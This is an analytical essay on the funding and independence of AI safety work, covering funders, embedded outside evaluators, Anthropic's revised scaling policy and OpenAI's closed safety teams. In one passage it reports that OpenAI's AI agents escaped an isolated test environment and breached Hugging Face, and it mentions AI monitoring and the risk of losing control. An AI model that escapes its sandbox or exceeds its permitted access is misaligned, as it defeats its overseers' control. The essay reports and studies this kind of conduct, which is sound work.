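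The companies also kept some control over the content. The settlement barred the foundation from any "personal attack on, or vilification of" a person or company. Lorillard, one of the four companies, accused the foundation of breaking this rule, and the dispute lasted until Delaware's Supreme Court sided with the foundation in 2006, three years after the main payments ended.

The foundation, now called Truth Initiative, survived because it had invested part of the money while it was coming in. Its experience suggests that a reform group should read the conditions of a guaranteed payment at least as carefully as the amount, and be wary of any condition that market competition alone can trigger.

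### Payers who lose money when accidents happen

Car insurers pay for crashes, so they have a financial reason to want fewer of them. Three insurance associations founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and insurers still fund it. The institute crashes cars into barriers and publishes a rating for each model. It generally buys the cars from dealers, so a manufacturer can't stop a test by refusing to supply one.

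The ratings can be unpleasant for manufacturers. In 2012 the institute introduced a test in which only the front corner of the car hits the barrier. It first tested 11 luxury and near-luxury models, and only three were rated acceptable or better. Manufacturers then redesigned their cars to pass. A charity that depended on donations from car companies would have found it much harder to introduce such a test.

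However, self-interest does not fully protect this funding. Suppose the institute costs $40 million a year and reduces claims by $100 million (both figures are invented). An insurer with a tenth of the market contributes $4 million and saves $10 million. If it stops paying, the institute loses a tenth of its budget. If the savings also fall by a tenth, the insurer saves $9 million instead of $10 million, but keeps the $4 million it would have paid in dues. Each insurer would therefore like the others to pay, just as each company in the model of preemption would like its rivals to cut pollution. Insurers may keep paying because the sums are small to them, or because their trade associations expect it.

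The insurers' interests also limit what the institute works on. Insurers fund research on crashes because crashes lead to claims, but they have no financial reason to fund research on exhaust fumes, which also harm people.

American nuclear power companies deal with the free-rider problem more directly, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. They created it in December 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that March and a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards. Teams from the institute inspect and grade each plant roughly every two years.

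Every company that runs a U.S. nuclear plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and each stands to lose a great deal from the others' mistakes. Another serious accident could turn the public against every reactor in the country. If damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, federal law may also require every reactor owner to contribute more than $100 million per reactor. Joseph Rees called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because of this shared risk.

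A regulator and an insurer add to the pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses the plants, can shut one down. It also accepts the institute's approval of training programmes, so a company that left the institute would have to satisfy the agency about its training some other way. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers the institute's grades when it sets premiums, so poor grades cost a company money even when nobody outside the industry sees them.

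Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests how much the nuclear industry's institute needed the government's support. The institute criticised the plant's managers for years with little result. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment, and the top executives soon left.

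The drawback of this arrangement is secrecy. The institute keeps its plant reports confidential, on the theory that staff will be franker about mistakes if the public can't read what they say. That may well be true, but outsiders then have to trust an industry's judgment of itself, and a regulator that relies on the same judgment could come to trust it too readily.

### Whether strict programmes work better, and whether they last

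All these designs try to hold companies to commitments they might later regret. Strict terms may keep companies from joining or drive them out, but most research on voluntary programmes is about whether members' performance improves, not whether the terms have these effects.

*When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programmes. Programmes with better "governance quality", meaning more rigorous internal rules and mechanisms, did more to improve their members' environmental and financial performance.

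The financial result is indirectly relevant to withdrawal, because a company that makes money from membership has a reason to stay. But the companies that choose strict programmes may be those that already expect to do well under strict rules. The analysis also measures performance rather than whether programmes survived. A strict programme that lost its members after two years would have left researchers little to study, so the 23 programmes probably include few early failures.

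Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety and environmental programme, shows that a reform programme can survive without performing well. The main American trade association for chemical companies adopted it in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and the safe transport of chemicals. In the early years, nobody from outside checked whether members followed the codes, and the association did not expel those that broke them.

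King and Lenox examined the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the same federal reports of toxic releases as Maxwell and colleagues, weighted the releases by each chemical's toxicity, and compared members with other chemical companies. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. Members improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that such a programme is hard to keep effective without explicit penalties.

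The results were worse in a later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), which estimated that from 1988 to 2001 members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than they would have outside the programme. Neither study can fully rule out that hidden differences between members and non-members affected its results, but both offer little support for the programme as it was then.

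The chemical industry's Responsible Care program is still running nearly four decades after it began. The industry's trade association has required its members to take part from the start, so a company that wants to leave the program must also give up the association's lobbying. In the 2000s the association began to require outside certification, which may have improved the program, but the membership rule has contributed at least as much to its survival.

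## Who pays for AI safety work

AI safety work depends mostly on companies and donors who are free to stop paying, because it has no equivalent of Britain's gambling levy. The work consists of research and testing meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, for example by deceiving their developers, escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon. Much of it concerns frontier AI developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that build the most capable general-purpose models.

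Different people control the money that is often described as AI companies' funding for safety. OpenAI pays its safety researchers from the company's budget, but a grant from a foundation that owns OpenAI shares, or a gift from an Anthropic engineer who has sold some stock, does not come from either company's budget.

| Source of money | Who can stop it | What would make it shrink |
|---|---|---|
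| A company's own safety team | Its executives | Cost-cutting, or competition for staff and computing power |
| Company grants and free use of models | Its executives | A tight budget, or a quarrel with the recipient |
| Industry bodies | The member companies | Members leaving or declining to pay again |
| Foundations that own AI company shares | The foundation's board | A fall in the share price |
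| Founders' and employees' own gifts | Each donor | A fall in the share price, or a delay in being able to sell |
| Older technology fortunes | Each donor | A fall in other technology shares, or a change of interests |

Spending on company safety teams is the hardest of these to estimate, because the same work can make a model both safer and easier to sell. Training a model to follow instructions reliably is one example.

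A company's charitable giving is a poor guide to how much it grants for AI safety. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Anthropic has committed $200 million to joint work with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place 1,000 fellows inside nonprofits. Neither commitment appears to be mainly for AI safety.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also pay outside researchers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded. Its *AI Safety Fund* dates from October 2023 and is worth just over $10 million. The donors also include the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn, so not all of the money comes from the companies.

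The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum has managed the fund directly since then. No company withdrew, but the change put the companies' own association in charge of grants to researchers who may criticise them. The fund has completed two rounds of grants, and the Forum plans to spend what remains on narrowly defined projects, so the fund may be winding down.

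### The largest donors

Foundations and individual donors give far more. The figures below are in millions of dollars and cover only AI safety. The 2026 figures are estimates, and some money may appear twice because funders sometimes give through each other.

| Funder | Where its money comes from | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Facebook fortune | 400 | 1,000 |
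| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, who helped to build Skype | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests | 30 | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Shares in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, supplied about three quarters of the 2025 total. If it had stopped, the other funders would have had to give about four times as much to keep the total the same.

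The $400 million is the sum of 226 grants on Coefficient's website, so it leaves out any that Coefficient did not publish. Coefficient gave about $1 billion to all causes that year.

The estimate of $1 billion for AI safety in 2026 is probably too high. TNW reports that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it a one-off allocation to global health charities. AI safety could receive the other $1 billion only if Coefficient gave nothing to the rest of its dozen or so causes. The Longview figure is also uncertain because it doubles what Longview seems to have directed in the first half of the year, and one very large gift in the spring would make it wrong.

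The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. That money is meant for the life sciences, the economic effects of AI, support for communities and what the foundation calls AI resilience, which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of the models. The table lists $250 million on the assumption that about a quarter of the total will go to safety. By the summer, the foundation had announced only about $130 million in grants.

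The OpenAI Foundation also has only about two staff working on AI safety grants, compared with about 70 at Coefficient. It is supposed to oversee OpenAI as well as make grants, but Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, warns that the foundation may lack the staff and access to do so. The campaign acknowledges that the foundation has made progress on its philanthropic goals, "if perhaps slowly".

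Founders and employees could eventually give much more than any of these funders. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees had about $370 billion between them for philanthropy. If they gave away 10% of that a year, they would give $37 billion. The 2026 estimates in the table add up to $1.75 billion, so about 5% of the $37 billion would double philanthropic funding for AI safety.

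Most of this money isn't available yet. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects around $40 billion a year in new giving, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their plans to list their shares. Until then, an employee may be very rich on paper and unable to give much away. Nobody knows how much of the new money donors would spend on safety. Berger points out that $40 billion is less than a tenth of what Americans already give, most of which goes to other causes.

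### Why access matters as much as money

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of an isolated testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside nonprofits, Redwood Research and METR, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Coefficient had granted Redwood about $36.6 million in November 2025. Philanthropy had paid for the expertise, but the investigators still needed OpenAI to give them access.

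Testing a model after its release is a poor substitute for evaluating it from inside the company. The Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it. A company may also use a model internally long before selling it. Much depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and outsiders can't learn about those from the model alone. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has a financial interest in this conclusion, but the breach supports it.

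METR, which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

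However, METR accepts free use of the companies' models, which it describes as significant. It also needs the companies to show it models and records that they don't release. By Emerson's definition, it depends on them heavily, even though none of its revenue comes from them.

If METR lost a major donor, several of the funders in the table could make up the difference, but none of them could replace the access METR would lose if Anthropic shut it out. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) estimated that each of its three main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. The total, $15 million, is less than 4% of Coefficient's listed AI safety grants for 2025.

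This kind of dependence can influence an evaluator long before anyone threatens to leave. In early 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with the companies affected the process and some of its judgment calls. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but a funding policy can't prevent such influence.

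### What the evaluators may publish

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work on those terms. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

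The terms differ in important ways. For METR's work at Anthropic, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company has no veto, and *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the company can require redactions. The other terms below come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its public summary of the agreement, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

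| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | "Ongoing", under Anthropic's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Who publishes | METR | Apollo | Transluce |
| What the company may redact | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
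| Further limits | Not announced | Apollo can report what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

An evaluator's right to publish is less useful if the company it evaluates can remove the evidence. Three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk and say where redactions affected them. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

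A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic's reason may be sound, but members of Parliament have to trust METR's reading of evidence that they can't see and that METR saw only with Anthropic's permission.

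Anthropic had much stronger powers over an earlier review but did not use them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that the company could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But that review drew only on a risk report that Anthropic had written itself. METR saw more in the later review, so the company had more to hide. The number of redactions is therefore a poor way to judge which arrangement gave the public more information.

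Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. This lets it appeal above OpenAI's managers, although the committee belongs to a foundation whose wealth is largely in OpenAI shares. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot. OpenAI provides the computing power and approves the staff who take part.

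Critics think OpenAI has delivered much less than it promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce itself rejects the description "employee-like". OpenAI answered that it expects to deepen the relationships and that the field has no standards for such work yet. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but considered them a retreat from the original pledge. He also thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

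OpenAI can end the pilots by not renewing them. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. It is less clear who can end METR's work at Anthropic. A month before the announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. That is probably still true in practice, because METR's team uses equipment and office space that Anthropic supplies.

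Revoking the access would embarrass Anthropic, which has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks and has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But Anthropic could still do it, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors when it dislikes their findings. Gyges also objects to METR's social ties to the companies, which METR discloses. Some METR staff have close friends at the companies, and METR works in a research centre that also hosts some of the companies' employees.

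### When all the donors own the same shares

A safety group's donors may all become poorer at once if they all hold shares in AI companies. A group with many such donors may therefore be less secure than it looks beside the fact-checkers that got half their income from Meta.

Suppose that each donor gives away a fixed share g of a holding worth E every year. The group's income is then

g₁E₁ + g₂E₂ + g₃E₃ + …

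If AI share prices fall by half, each donation also falls by half, even if no donor has changed their mind about AI safety. A group with 20 donors who each gave $100,000 would see its income fall from $2 million to $1 million, the same drop as a group with one $2 million donor.

In practice the donors' fortunes would not move in perfect step. Suppose that each one's giving typically varies by 50% (its standard deviation), that there are n equal donors, and that the correlation between any two is ρ. Total giving then varies by

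50% × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With 20 unrelated donors, the correlation between their donations (ρ) is 0 and the total varies by only 11%. If ρ is 0.8, the total varies by 45%, barely less than with a single donor, and adding another hundred donors of the same kind would hardly reduce that. Money from other kinds of sources helps more. If donors halved their giving but government funding held steady, a group that gets 40% of its income from a government would lose 30% of its income instead of half.

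Safety funders whose fortunes came from older technology companies can still be exposed to the AI industry. Meta, the source of most of Coefficient's money, is spending heavily on AI. Moskovitz, Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and Macroscopic (under an earlier name) all invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round. They may have sold or given away those shares since, but a sharp fall in AI shares could still reduce several of the largest safety budgets at once.

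Donors can give a larger share of their wealth if its value falls. If the $370 billion in Ransohoff's estimate fell by half, its owners could keep giving $37 billion a year by paying out 20% instead of 10%, though without any recovery the money would be gone in five years. An employee could also sell shares while prices are high and put the proceeds into a charitable fund. They could not take the money back, and a later crash in AI shares would not shrink it if the fund held safer assets. The risk is greatest for gifts that donors have promised but not yet made.

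TNW argues that if share prices fell, the budget for checking AI would shrink just as the case for checking it grew stronger. Whether the case would grow stronger depends on why prices fell. If they fell because AI had stopped improving, some safety work would be less urgent. If they fell after a serious accident, or because companies were struggling to pay for their data centres while their models kept improving, safety groups would lose money when they were needed most. Companies short of money might also cut their own safety teams.

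Berger defends philanthropy's role because governments can't move as fast and, as he says of the AI companies, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He notes that government safety institutes in the United States and Britain have struggled to keep staff. He thinks philanthropy can provide public goods until regulators are ready. The investigation at OpenAI is good evidence for his point about speed, since Redwood already had the money and people when the breach happened.

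Berger's argument gives donors a strong reason to pay now, but it doesn't remove the correlation. If regulators take ten years to get ready, philanthropy may have to keep funding the work through a crash in AI shares. He also says that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", which is fair, given where most of its money has come from. That distinction will matter less if the field comes to rely on gifts from Anthropic's founders and employees.

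Such donors may also hesitate to fund work that would lower the value of their shares. A 1% fall would cost the holders of the $370 billion about $3.7 billion, roughly twice the estimated safety grants for 2026. Tallinn is a counterexample. He invested in Anthropic, yet his philanthropic priorities include speed limits on AI development, stricter liability laws and off-switches, any of which could make an AI company less valuable.

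## Which causes of withdrawal apply to AI safety

The frontier AI developers' record up to December 2026 is mixed. OpenAI closed two teams with "alignment" in their names, and Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise. But both companies let outside evaluators see much more of their work, only months after the Hugging Face breach gave OpenAI a good reason to be secretive.

### Regulation is a threat but not a certainty

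Political pressure on AI companies grew in the autumn of 2026. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

Some members of Congress want to go much further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason magazine, it would pause the development of advanced AI and outlaw AI that far surpasses human abilities, along with some systems that might lead to it. The bill has not become law, but in an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly.

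A strict law is therefore plausible but far from certain. The preemption model predicts that companies will support reform in those conditions, because supporting it costs them much less than a ban would.

The companies did expand their support that autumn, but this is only modest evidence for the model because the Hugging Face breach had already happened. A company embarrassed by an accident has reasons to invite outsiders in even if no new law is likely.

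The FTC's inquiry fits less well, because voluntary work can't prevent an investigation that has already begun, though it might soften the outcome. The inquiry might also make companies wary of outside evaluators, whose findings could become evidence against them. There is little sign of that so far, since OpenAI announced its agreements with four evaluators a month after the subpoenas became public.

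Companies and their executives can also fight regulation directly. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict AI rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, about ten times the size of the industry's joint AI Safety Fund. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Funding reform to preempt regulation is meant to avoid such a fight, so an industry that pays for both is either hedging or divided.

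The AI industry is at least divided over regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Like the oil companies that defended methane rules, Anthropic may believe in the safeguards it supports, expect them to burden its rivals more, or both.

If the model is right, AI companies will support safety work as long as this uncertainty lasts, and will stop if the political committees win and Congress loses interest. Evaluators might still do well if a strict law became inevitable, because a law that required outside testing would protect them better than any company's pledge.

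### Anthropic loosens a promise before it falls due

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The May 2025 version allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a danger threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. Futurism describes the core commitment, which dated from 2023, as a promise to stop training and refuse to deploy a system that Anthropic couldn't guarantee was properly protected.

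Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) expands on this reasoning. It argues that if one developer paused and the others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

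The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to follow the recommendations only in certain situations where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. This resembles a threshold in Granovetter's sense, except that each company is waiting for others to join rather than leave. If every developer takes this position, none will be the first to follow the recommendations.

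Competitors that agree to slow product development together could face the kind of antitrust claim that frightened the banks, unless a government approves the arrangement. A promise that one company makes alone is legally safer but much more expensive to keep.

The change looks a lot like the packaging pledges. Anthropic won praise for the promise in 2023, when its models were far from most of the thresholds, and removed it as the models got closer. The timing doesn't prove that cost was the motive. The Anthropic employee who led the revision says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for it for about a year, and points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy if other developers did not make similar commitments.

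That defence is accurate but awkward for Anthropic, as he partly concedes. The company let people believe that its promise was binding, and he accepts that the company was responsible for that impression. Anyone who relied on the promise was relying on Anthropic to keep agreeing with it.

Anthropic has also been revising the policy more often. It issued four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between February and July 2026. Outsiders can hardly hold a company to a policy that changes this often, although frequent changes may be reasonable when the technology moves so fast, and Anthropic publishes a record of what changed with each version. California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each company writes its own framework and can amend it.

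### The threshold that Anthropic says it has met

One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic would meet it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also meet the threshold if it observed or expected AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI was contributing much, and automation was a plausible cause of a substantial part of the increase.

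Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, for a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81 times, so a company moving at double the pace would improve 81-fold in a single year.

In an amended filing for its planned stock market listing, dated 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had determined that it met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the determination concerned Anthropic's expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model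 rather than the trend.

Under the 2025 policy, a similar threshold called for security strong enough to stop state-backed attackers from stealing the model. Anthropic now lists comparable security among its recommendations for the industry. It also recommends that a developer at this threshold be able to argue convincingly that neither a foreign government nor the developer's own staff, including the chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself.

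What Anthropic promises to do alone is more modest:

- complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- log all critical AI development work, and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or by AI systems;
- test its models' behaviour systematically, including by examining their internal workings;
- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
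- publish its progress in risk reports, which at least one expert and disinterested outside party must review.

Nothing on the list obliges Anthropic to pause, though the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Several items depend on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that Anthropic describes as public targets, not hard commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says that at this threshold the company commits to pursue the roadmap's relevant goals. This is much less risky for Anthropic than promising to reach them.

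The firmest requirement is outside review. Once a model passes the threshold, Anthropic must arrange a full outside review of any risk report whose published version omits information needed to judge the risk. Reviewers receive a nearly complete copy and can publish their criticisms, as long as they don't reveal confidential information. In this respect, passing the threshold increased Anthropic's obligations to outsiders.

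Anthropic could probably have waited to declare the threshold met, since its current models did not require the declaration. Its decision not to wait counts against the idea that it avoids its commitments whenever they take effect. But the February revision had already removed the most expensive consequence of the declaration. Zinner found no announcement in Anthropic's newsroom, only the filing, and a company can be sued for misleading investors in a filing. Securities law may therefore have contributed as much to the disclosure as the safety policy did.

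Faster research also makes it harder to bring the old promise back. If the pace of progress has doubled, a six-month pause sets a company back as far as a year's pause used to. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) indicates how much progress the company would give up. Computing power is still growing at its old rate, so Cotra estimates that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Improving algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, a two- to threefold speed-up in algorithms requires labour to be sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.

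Cotra settles on roughly ten times, because good ideas get harder to find, and stresses that the estimate is very uncertain. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the confidential evidence.

Taken together, the policy changes remove the costliest promise, the pause, but do not end safety work. People who value the research would find this more reassuring than people who were counting on the pause.

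### Teams that executives can close

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in July 2023. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, when both men left.

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply into its other research to help meet its safety goals. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over alignment research. But Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month that the team never received the 20% it had been promised.

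OpenAI's promise of 20% of the computing power available in 2023 should have become easier to keep each year. If the company's computing power doubled annually, the promised amount would have fallen to 5% of the total after two years. If Fortune's report is right, OpenAI still failed to provide it. That suggests executives disagreed about priorities, or that every team wanted more computing power than it could have.

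The Mission Alignment team was smaller, and its job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity. OpenAI created the team in September 2024, and Platformer reported in February 2026 that the company had disbanded it. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation in a fast-moving business. It moved the six or seven members to other teams and said they would do similar work there. Joshua Achiam, who had led the team, became OpenAI's "chief futurist".

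These closures differ from the cuts at Twitter, where people lost their jobs and the company took longer to answer users' complaints. OpenAI kept many of the people, and the company may be right that safety researchers achieve more inside the teams that build the models. But spreading people out makes their work easier to neglect. A separate team has a leader who can complain about its budget, as Leike did. When its members join other teams, outsiders can't tell whether the work continues.

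In February 2026, the month it disbanded Mission Alignment, OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the British government's AI Security Institute. The sum is small for OpenAI, but the grant makes a general loss of interest in safety a less convincing explanation.

Executive discretion is the cause of withdrawal that most clearly applies to AI safety. Nobody outside OpenAI had to approve either closure, and neither required a political threat or a fall in revenue. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to do similar work, which limited the damage somewhat by keeping him in the industry. That protection depends on at least one competitor still wanting to hire such researchers.

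### What happens to critics

In 2025, OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, one of its co-founders, over its plans to restructure. It used the case to subpoena nonprofits that had criticised it. NBC News counted at least seven. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had campaigned for an AI safety law in California, said a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home. OpenAI was seeking private messages, including some about the law.

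Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in court and that OpenAI wanted to know who was behind its critics. Encode had filed a brief in the case, so some questions were reasonable, but messages about a state law had little to do with Musk's claims. The Midas Project, a small watchdog that said it had no money from Musk, reported that the subpoena had made it hard to get insurance.

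OpenAI had never funded these groups, so this was not a withdrawal of support. But it shows that a company can still make criticism expensive for groups that don't depend on its money, by leaving them with legal bills.

METR had a very different experience with Anthropic, even though it relies on the company for access. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was accelerating its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain confidential version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible.

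METR, which had read both versions, published its criticism on 5 November. It calculated that one set of confidential figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 and thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. Five days after the review appeared, Anthropic said it had met the threshold.

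The criticism was uncomfortable and well publicised. METR's companion finding was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and AP (2026) reported it the day it came out. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic announced no change to METR's access in the following month.

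METR had already criticised Anthropic in May, when METR (2026) found that the company's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. From 12 August, Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. When METR (2026) summarised its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic could still review and edit the text. By November, METR controlled its own conclusions, though Anthropic could redact the evidence.

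A company that wanted to punish criticism would have done the opposite. Access has also spread, since METR now lists Amazon as a partner in addition to the four companies in its pilot risk assessment.

Anthropic and OpenAI may both accept criticism of how they measure risk more readily than opposition to what they want to do. METR disputed a measurement and agreed that the immediate risk was low, while the groups that OpenAI subpoenaed had opposed its corporate plans, and some had campaigned for binding laws. OpenAI also later gave METR and three other evaluators access, so it would be too simple to conclude that Anthropic tolerates critics and OpenAI doesn't. Testing this explanation would require an evaluator with this kind of access to say publicly that a profitable model should not be released.

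### Slower growth and new shareholders

AI companies have so far had plenty of money for safety work. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 but was still fast. Fortune reported that the company's revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter to $17 billion, after growing 144% the quarter before. Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive computing contracts.

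Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. The company has promised to spend about $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on computing. If growth slowed much further, it would have to cut spending or raise more money.

AI companies would save little by cutting safety researchers' salaries. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimates that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If there are 400 of them and each costs $1 million a year, employing them all would cost Anthropic $400 million a year, about 0.6% of its annualized third-quarter revenue. Computing power is a more likely source of conflict, because a chip that runs a safety experiment can't serve a customer at the same time.

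A stock market listing will bring new shareholders who may object to costly safety measures, but they will have little power to impose their view. Mowshowitz reports that a special class of shares lets Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely. The founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. This arrangement protects safety work from impatient investors, but offers little protection if the founders stop valuing that work.

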